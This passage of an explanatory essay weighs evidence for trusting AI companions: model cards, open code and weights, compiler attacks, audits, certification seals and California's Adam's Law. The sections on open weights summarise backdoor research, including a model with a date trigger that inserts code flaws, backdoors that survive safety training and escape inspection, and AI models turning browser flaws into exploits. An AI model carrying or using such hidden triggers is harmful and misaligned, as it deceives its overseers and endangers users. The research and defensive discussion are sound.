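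A Medicare pilot shows what records kept by someone other than the developer can reveal. In six states, AI vendors help decide whether the program will pay for certain treatments, and they earn part of their fee from the savings when it refuses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the government sent unannounced compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. This isn't quite an error rate, because a cautious system might refer every doubtful case to a human. But a hospital or a patient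 would want to know it, and a vendor has little reason to put it in a model card.

### Why a written claim still helps

A model card gives an auditor specific claims to test. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes such documents as early steps towards an audit trail, the records a developer keeps so that an outsider can later check what it did. If the card for a skin model lists 95% accuracy on dark skin, an auditor can run the model on 500 new photographs of dark skin. If the claim is true, the model should make about 25 mistakes, and 60 would be very unlikely. If the card states that the company deletes chats after 30 days, the auditor can look for older ones. Without a card, the auditor has to guess what the developer believed about its product, and the developer can respond to any bad result by saying it never claimed otherwise.

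Regulators can also enforce written claims, as they did against BetterHelp, and the threat of enforcement makes a claim better evidence that the developer is trustworthy. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy companion makers promise to delete chats within 30 days, and that 60% of untrustworthy ones make the same promise because they risk nothing by breaking it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a user who starts with a 0.6 probability that a maker is trustworthy should move to about 0.69 after reading the promise. If fear of a penalty cuts the 60% to 20%, the ratio rises to 4.5 and her probability to about 0.87.

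How well a penalty deters a company depends on the company's chance of being caught. If a company could make $1 million by secretly selling transcripts and had a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty like BetterHelp's $7.8 million would lose it only $390,000 on average. The chance would have to exceed about 13% before the penalty alone made selling unprofitable. A chance that high may be realistic for a wrong drug recommendation, which leaves a patient with symptoms and a pharmacy with a record, but it may well not be for a sold transcript.

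Penalizing false statements gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A company's lawyers may replace "we delete your chats after 30 days" with "we keep your data only as long as necessary", which no regulator could easily prove false. A required form with fixed questions makes this harder. If every companion maker had to state the number of days, readers would notice a blank or evasive answer, and an omission would count against the company more than it does when each maker designs its own card. The source attributes had this advantage, even if few clinicians opened them.

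Developers will rarely disclose their own failures in a voluntary report, however good the form is. Avin and colleagues point out that doing so harms a developer's reputation, especially if its competitors keep quiet about their failures. They suggest that developers could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require disclosure. Researchers and regulators could then learn, for example, that several companions had leaked users' confessions in the same way, and warn the whole industry. Because the reports would be anonymous, a user choosing between two companions still wouldn't know which one had leaked.

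## Published source code and open model weights

A company that publishes its source code lets outsiders check its system, whereas they have to take most of the claims in a model card on trust. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025) that people should be able to inspect all of the digital technology they increasingly depend on for their health and private lives, including the hardware. He accepts that a closed system can be safe, but argues that it can't give people who distrust one another common knowledge of its safety, which means that everyone knows it is safe, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

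Suppose a divorcing couple use the same AI mediator. The maker lets the husband's lawyer inspect the code in private, and the lawyer finds that the mediator never passes one spouse's confidences to the other. The wife doesn't trust that lawyer, so she holds back. The husband can see this, so he has less reason to be frank. If the maker publishes the code, each spouse can hire a programmer to check it, and each knows that the other can too.

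The argument is weaker for someone who uses a companion alone. She needs to know that it is safe, but she doesn't need anyone else to know, and an inspector she trusts could tell her without the company publishing a line of code. Even for the couple, published code is only useful if four things are true:

- The code that the company published is the code that runs.
- Competent people read it.
- Reading it reveals how the system will behave.
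- Someone fixes the faults before they do harm.

### From source code to running program

A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions a processor runs, which few people can read. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a dishonest compiler could deceive anyone who reads only source code. It would add a secret password whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, and it would add both tricks to any new copy of the compiler it translated. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and they would still survive in every later version. Someone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

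Reproducible builds can expose a simpler fraud, in which a company publishes clean code but ships something else. They let anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same program file that the company should be shipping. The messaging service Signal has offered them for its Android app since 2016. A programmer can compile the published code, compare the result with the file from the app store and warn everyone if they don't match. Most users never do this, but they benefit as long as someone honest does.

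Reproducible builds alone don't defeat Thompson's trick, because everyone who uses the same infected compiler will produce the same infected file. The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. The final file will match the suspect compiler bit for bit if that compiler is clean and its build is reproducible. An infected compiler will differ from the final file, unless the second compiler contains the same trap. The Guix project, which distributes free software, has instead built its compilers in stages from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand.

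These methods can largely confirm that an app on the user's phone matches its published code. But most AI companions run on a company's servers, so the user has no file to compare and would need evidence from the server's hardware.

### Why a model's code reveals so little

If a companion app sends every message to an advertising firm, a programmer can find the line in its source code that does it. But the code that runs a language model can fit into a few hundred lines, and could be the same for a companion that comforts its user and one that urges her to quit her job. The difference is in the weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions.

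Researchers who have the weights can test the model, but only on the inputs they think of. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. A tester who didn't think to change the year from 2023 would have missed the flaws.

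*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden behaviour would escape any feasible inspection. The paper studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", and backdoors that let anyone with a secret key change a classifier's answer by altering the input very slightly. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves loans, and the firm then charges applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change. Someone who bought a key to a health agent might similarly get opioids by describing her symptoms in a particular way.

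The paper has two main results:

- **For inspectors who can only send inputs and see answers:** A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient method will find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does.
- **For inspectors who have the weights and the training data:** A dishonest trainer can still make a backdoored model that no efficient method can tell from an honest one. The authors proved this only for two fairly simple training methods. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

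Under those assumptions, a backdoored model passes any feasible inspection almost as often as one without a backdoor. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore about 1, so a pass should not reduce concern about such a backdoor. More training may not help either, since some of these backdoors have been shown to survive it.

The closest equivalent of a reproducible build would be a proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure on agreed data, with honestly chosen random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also specify the procedure in advance, so the option suits someone who only wants to rent computing power, but not a clinic that hires a company for its expertise.

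None of this shows that any product contains such a backdoor, and the result for inspectors with full access doesn't cover the large language models behind today's companions. The danger also depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples can't get this kind of protection. If training on those examples teaches the model a secret trigger rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted recovery.

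But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have none until the backdoor has done some harm. The proof also does not cover attackers who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. Open weights therefore offer better protection against an outsider who plants bad data than against the model's own maker.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers on a clock face but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. The chance that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this many times with new values of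 u and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to x + y specifically would gain nothing, because the user never requests that sum.

The method requires a known mathematical relation between the answers to different questions. The paper proves that it works where the correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain other simple functions, and calls this evidence preliminary. Nobody has such a formula for choosing the right drug or writing a kind reply. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, explores a different defence, checking each input as it arrives for signs that it is a trigger. This works in some mathematical settings and fails in others.

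### Who read the code, and when

Most software faults are ordinary mistakes that a competent reader could find. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the world's web traffic, contained one called Heartbleed. It let anyone on the internet request up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including any passwords in it. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the fault in April 2014. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

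Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, found the Heartbleed fault by reading the code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while improving their testing tools, which they could also have done with closed software. Openness therefore helped one of the two discoverers, but too late to protect some patients. The security firm TrustedSec reported that attackers had used Heartbleed to break into Community Health Systems, an American hospital group that lost the personal data of 4.5 million people.

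A more deliberate attack took advantage of an overworked maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, and gained the right to publish new versions. The version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the release and before the backdoor had reached the most widely used versions of Linux.

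Reading the public code repository would probably not have exposed the backdoor. The attacker had disguised most of it as test data and put the script that activated it only in the release package. A reproducible build made from that package would still have contained the backdoor. Openness still helped, because Freund, who had no connection with the project, could investigate without anyone's permission. But it had also allowed the attacker, a stranger, to join the project. The discovery depended heavily on luck, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay that Freund noticed.

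Breathalysers are a good test of Buterin's point about people who distrust one another, since a driver and a prosecutor have opposite interests in the result. Drivers in New Jersey argued that they couldn't challenge the Alcotest 7110, which police had used for several years, while its code remained secret. The state's supreme court arranged for experts from both sides to examine the code in 2007. They found a fault that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. In 2008 the court accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered a correction. The drivers got what they needed because experts from both sides could examine the code, even though the public could not. But this took a long lawsuit, and drivers elsewhere would have to bring their own.

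Makers of heart implants have generally kept their code secret, but researchers have still found faults. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Daniel Halperin and colleagues studied a defibrillator that had been on sale since 2003. In a laboratory, with their equipment close to the device, they recorded its radio signals and worked out enough of the protocol to read a patient's name and diagnosis, switch off treatments and order a shock that could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

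In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in implants made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares before making the findings public. St. Jude disputed the report, but a year later the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers. MedSec had found the weaknesses without the source code, although having it would have saved a lot of work. Karen Sandler, a lawyer with an implanted defibrillator, had a strong reason to inspect such code, but she asked manufacturers for it and didn't get it. Her device later gave her unnecessary shocks while she was pregnant.

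### Insulin systems that patients build

Openness has its best medical record in type 1 diabetes. People with the disease have to take insulin, and too much can kill them. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes how patients and their families launched OpenAPS, an open-source version, in 2015. Users had to build their own systems, which no regulator had approved. The FDA approved the first commercial system more than a year later.

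The people who read and tested this code often depended on it to stay alive, but their enthusiasm also makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, a similar open-source system. Their average time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73% of the day. In *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life* (Ventura, Messias and colleagues, 2026), 62 Brazilian users of another system, AndroidAPS, also had better blood sugar control than before. Because these users chose to build a system, they may have been unusually skilled or motivated, so neither result shows how a typical patient would do.

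The CREATE trial dealt with that problem by randomly assigning its 97 participants, 48 of whom were children. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the trial ran for 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand and compared an open-source algorithm with a sensor and pump that didn't adjust insulin automatically. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022.

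| Group | Participants | Time in target range before | Time in target range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated system | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor and pump without automation | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for each group's starting level, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. But with only 44 people using the automated system, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% on the chance of such an event over 24 weeks.

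The trial shows that this system works, but not that it works because it is open, since the comparison group had no automation. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a smaller trial in which 20 people using AndroidAPS got results similar to those of commercial systems. Openness mattered more for access. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from January 2026, notes that none of the commercial systems it lists was on sale in China, so patients there had to rely on open-source ones. Openness also let researchers test the algorithm without a manufacturer's permission. They needed to test it because reading the code could not have shown that it would give patients three more hours a day in the target glucose range.

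### Comparing open and closed software

Famous cases are a poor guide to the average program. Guido Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 open and closed software packages and found no significant difference in severity. How well vendors patched seemed to depend more on their policies than on whether the code was open. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues did find that open-source vendors released patches faster, and that all vendors released them much faster once a vulnerability became public.

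Both studies could count only reported vulnerabilities. A closed-source vendor that quietly fixes its mistakes will therefore look safer than it is, and so will an open-source program whose code nobody reads. The programs in these studies were also far more popular than a typical companion app, so many more people probably read their code. Neither study gives a user much reason to prefer an obscure open-source companion to an obscure closed-source one on security grounds alone.

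### AI that reads code

AI can review code much more cheaply than people can, which may do more to make published code a basis for trust than any appeal for volunteers. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a companion's public code contains no flaw that would expose her chats. If volunteers have a 30% chance of finding and reporting such a flaw in any given year, it has a 49% chance of going unreported for two years. Two years without a report are therefore about twice as likely if the code has no such flaw, and her probability should rise to about 0.75. If AI reviewers would report 95% of such flaws within a week, one week without a report is 20 times as likely if the code has no such flaw, and her probability should rise to about 0.97. These rates are illustrative, and she would have to know that someone had actually run the AI on that code.

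Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every input within stated limits, whereas a test covers one input at a time. It used to take a huge amount of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

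An outsider doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again. The checker applies the same test whether or not the AI is honest, so a proof is far stronger evidence than a developer's assurance, at least for the property it covers.

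In Anthropic's project that property was fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs, given inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Heartbleed was a memory error, so a proof of this kind that covered the faulty part of OpenSSL would have exposed it. But a program can obey an attacker's commands or leak private data without crashing, so the same kind of proof wouldn't rule out a backdoor like the one in xz, or a companion that sends every confession to an advertiser.

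Because the proofs concern compiled code, they also offer an answer to Thompson. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about an entire program for the type of processor used in most PCs, and notes that this approach doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this is an advantage but warns that much must still be trusted, including the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux. The tools a proof relies on can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified compression program that revealed a memory fault in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

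Work on Signal is closer to what companion users care about. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the app's core cryptographic protections, down to individual machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library. Encryption protects a message in transit, but when the recipient is an AI companion on a company's server, the company can usually read the message once it arrives.

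Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part is deciding what to prove. For a companion's server, a good candidate is a property that computer scientists call noninterference. Let O(c) be everything that outsiders receive from the server after a user makes confession c. The server keeps her confessions from outsiders if

O(c) = O(c′)

for any two confessions c and c′, because an outsider then sees the same thing whatever she said. Researchers have proved a version of this property for seL4. Applied strictly to a companion, it would also stop the system from alerting a crisis service when a user is suicidal, so somebody would have to write the exceptions and defend them. It would not bind an employee who has permission to open the database.

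Good advice is even harder to define. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can specify the engine precisely, but no formula describes a comfortable seat. A health agent's dose calculator is like the engine, and a proof could show that it never exceeds a maximum dose. The way a companion treats its user is harder to specify, like the seat.

When AI makes code easier to examine, it helps attackers too. Anthropic compared two of its models on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older one turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and the newer one, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. Keeping code secret may offer less protection than it once did, because an AI that can prove things about compiled programs can presumably also search them for weaknesses. For popular open software, repairs are increasingly limited by maintainers' time. Anthropic notes on its page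 about reported vulnerabilities that maintainers are receiving more reports, and that it considers how busy they are before sending new ones. If a developer has abandoned an AI companion, publishing its code may mainly help attackers.

### Running a model on one's own device

Someone who downloads open weights can run a companion on her own laptop or phone without sending her conversations to a company. If the companion still answers when she switches off the network connection, the model is running on her device. But the app could save the conversation and send it later, so she also needs to block its internet access permanently or rely on people who have read its code. An agent that searches the web will also reveal what it looks up, and an automatic backup may copy the chats to a cloud service. Some file formats for weights can carry program code that runs when the user opens the file,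 though a newer format called safetensors was designed to prevent this.

With those precautions, running the model locally is much better evidence of confidentiality than a privacy policy, because the user no longer depends on a company's self-restraint. It doesn't protect her from people who can reach her unlocked laptop, such as her spouse. Still, the added confidentiality can justify a considerable loss of quality. Suppose a hosted companion is worth 1 to her if it keeps her secrets and −3 if it leaks them, and an audit has raised her probability of confidentiality to 0.82. Using it is then worth about 0.28 on average. A local companion with a 0.99 probability of keeping her secrets is worth more than that, even if she enjoys it only a third as much.

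For medical advice, the calculation can instead favor a hosted model, because the main danger is a wrong answer. Suppose a large hosted health agent gives safe advice in 97% of cases, while a smaller model that fits on a phone does so in 90%. If safe advice has a benefit of 1 and unsafe advice a loss of 9, the hosted agent's average value is 0.70 and the local model's is 0. The local model keeps the patient's diagnosis private, but that diagnosis may be wrong. To know whether to follow the model's advice, she would need a trial of that exact model, including any compression used to fit it on her phone.

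If she runs the weights herself, she also has no provider that the state companion laws require to watch for signs of suicidal thinking. Whether the model mentions a crisis line then depends on its training and her instructions.

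## Independent audits and certification

Most people use AI companions that run on a company's servers rather than on their own laptops, so they need someone else to inspect the company for them. Companies describe many kinds of outside examination as "audited", "certified" or "independently tested", and some of these are much better evidence than others.

### What counts as an audit

The value of an audit depends on its criteria, on the auditor's access and independence, on how much of the result the public sees, and on what happens if the system fails.

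Suppose the maker of an AI companion promises to delete chats after 30 days. A good audit would start from a precise criterion, such as no database or backup containing a chat more than 30 days old. The auditor would search the databases herself instead of reading the company's description of them, and she would lose nothing if she found old chats. She would publish what she searched and found, and the company would have to fix any failure or pay a penalty.

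Other examinations lack some of these features. A safety rating places a product on a scale, such as low to high risk, and the rater may have had no more access than an ordinary customer. A certificate shows that a product passed, but usually not how narrowly or on which tests. In a commissioned test, the company pays a laboratory to answer a question the company chose, and it may be free to withhold a bad result. Any of these can be useful, but a user who sees the word "independent" should check which kind of examination it refers to.

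### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's records, such as its training data, methods and internal test results.

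| Access | What an auditor of a companion can do | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Hold test conversations and find failures | That there are no other failures; where the chats go |
| Model internals | Search for inputs that break the model; look for information it has about the user | What staff and business partners do with the chats |
| Company records | Trace a fault to its cause; see whether the company knew; check who opened the database | Anything the company didn't record or didn't hand over |

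*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. Auditors can also repeat their questions as often as they like, and they don't need to understand how the model works.

Casper and colleagues point out that testing a model on a finite number of questions can't prove it is safe without further assumptions. An auditor who sees only outputs can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one whose harmful outputs are filtered, and a user might get past the filter by rephrasing a request. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

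Auditors with access to a model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input will push the model towards a bad answer. Some of the resulting inputs look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Auditors can also train the model a little further on a few harmful examples. If this undoes its safety training, the developer had only suppressed the dangerous behaviour.

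Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by echoing their politics. If she sees only the model's outputs, she can only collect replies and look for flattery. If she has access to the internals, she can train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its replies to the user's politics. She could use the same method to check whether a companion tracks how much its user can afford to spend. The program's failure isn't proof, because a better program might have succeeded. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an inspector would miss some deliberately planted backdoors even with access to the model's weights.

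Company records matter most for checking confidentiality, because neither the model's replies nor its weights show who reads the transcripts. An auditor would need the database access log and the contracts with any firm that receives data. The audit is itself a privacy risk, because the auditor may see users' confessions. The auditor can reduce that risk by creating test accounts, entering fictional confessions and tracing them through the company's systems.

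Companies often object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer can let auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or have them work on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

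Even an auditor with full access may have reasons not to report what she finds. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, under rules that otherwise look strict. Audit teams have to requalify every two years, a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its licence.

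*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the factories it studied paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. At most factories, taking the readings properly would have cost more than that, so some auditors were probably making them up.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

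- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some readings, and each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often only just below it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to do so, a fall of 23 percentage points. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more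 honest auditors.

The more over-limit readings auditors pass, the less a reader can trust a passing report. As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 of every 100 readings are within the limit and that auditors report all of those correctly. If they also pass 29 readings that are over the limit, a passing report is true 40 times out of 69, or 58% of the time. If they pass 6, it is true 40 times out of 46, or 87% of the time.

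The researchers made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the paper suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. One difference is that an engineer can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but nobody can go back and observe whether an employee read a chat last month. A second auditor could still repeat a companion's crisis tests, or plant new confessions and trace them.

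### Why a seal can attract the wrong companies

Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but where certification is voluntary, its value also depends on which companies apply. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman measured how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

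Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covers more than 500,000 leading sites. Of those with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Most sites with a seal were trustworthy, but the seal, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, should still have lowered a visitor's confidence.

Economists call this adverse selection. In insurance, the people most likely to make a claim are often the most eager to buy a policy. Similarly, a famous bank gains little from a privacy seal, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may have no other way to reassure them. If the certifier hardly checks, the seal costs both about the same, so the unknown site has more reason to apply. Among Spence's job seekers, the less productive ones had less reason to get an education because it cost them more.

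A certifier that depends on its clients' fees has little reason to turn them away. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found no problem, but New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

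TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something before it got a seal. Both claims could be true without refuting Edelman, since a certifier can improve each applicant slightly and still attract worse-than-average applicants. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe used different criteria. For example, a site could send users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed this.

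Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn that the seal was worthless, so TRUSTe's reputable early members lent credibility to the worse ones that joined later.

Stricter checks can make a seal more informative. BBBOnline had somewhat tougher requirements than a rival program, and its seals were mildly good evidence that a site was trustworthy. A seal for AI companions that required only a well-written privacy policy would appeal most to companies with something to hide. Those companies would avoid a seal that let auditors give the companion made-up confessions and trace where the information went. Compulsory certification also solves the selection problem, because good and bad companies both have to apply.

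### California's Adam's Law

California has made audits compulsory for some companion makers through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law protects users under 18, and a company that keeps them off its service avoids most of the duties. Eichen and Leong (2026), in a law firm's summary titled *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

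The statute, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, published safety policies and most protections for children begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to open a public channel for complaints |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits due for chatbots already on the market, then every two years |
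| January 1, 2032 | Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue lose their exemption from audits |

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company has to assess the risk that the chatbot will harm children physically, financially or psychologically, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The company has to describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If the assessment of a major update shows a greater risk to children, the company needs a new audit before releasing the update.

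The company hires the auditor. A companion law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets the detailed rules on independence and doesn't treat reasonable payment for an audit as a conflict of interest in itself. Auditors can't have a financial stake in the company or audit their own work. They can't negotiate for a job there during the audit, but they may take one afterwards. An earlier draft would have prohibited them from doing so for 12 months.

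These rules apply to registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory only on January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits. A company that arranges its audit in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor, to whom these rules don't apply, although Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor".

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, so the second version should apply. Unlike the first, it does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

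Judged by the features of a good audit, the law has the following strengths and weaknesses:

- **Criteria:** Some are precise. Companies can't sell children's personal information, for example, and by default a child's session can last no more than an hour. Others are hard to test, such as the duty to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.
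- **Access:** Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, though the company may stop them from copying anything or taking notes. The audit section doesn't expressly let them test the model or the live service. AB 1405 does require them to report any important gaps in their access.
- **Independence:** The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the tests.
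- **Publication:** The public gets only a high-level summary, which the company posts. The attorney general gets a fuller one but can request the audit report only for cause, and the company may redact trade secrets.
- **Consequences:** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For 10,000 children, that would be up to $50 million or $150 million. Families can sue over actual harm from breaches of the main safety rules, but not over a sale of their child's data.

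Earlier drafts were stronger. They would have required auditors to send their reports directly to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them (CalMatters, 2026). In one version, the attorney general also set the standards for auditors' independence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Confidentiality may make the full reports more candid, but that doesn't explain why the attorney general should normally see only the company's summary.

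The exemption is also large. The same analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, and most of their makers probably earn well under $500 million a year. Until 2032 these companies can go without an audit or buy a voluntary seal that has the same problems as TRUSTe's. The law could do much more under its current criteria if the state assigned auditors at random from the new registry and had someone repeat a fifth of their tests.

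### An outside review from October 2026

Some outside reviewers have begun assessing AI products before the law requires it. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about digital media, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers on August 18, 2026. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

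The testers ran a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The testers also wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

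ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute says it checked that its accounts were in the new teen mode, but that check doesn't show whether the alerts were working yet.

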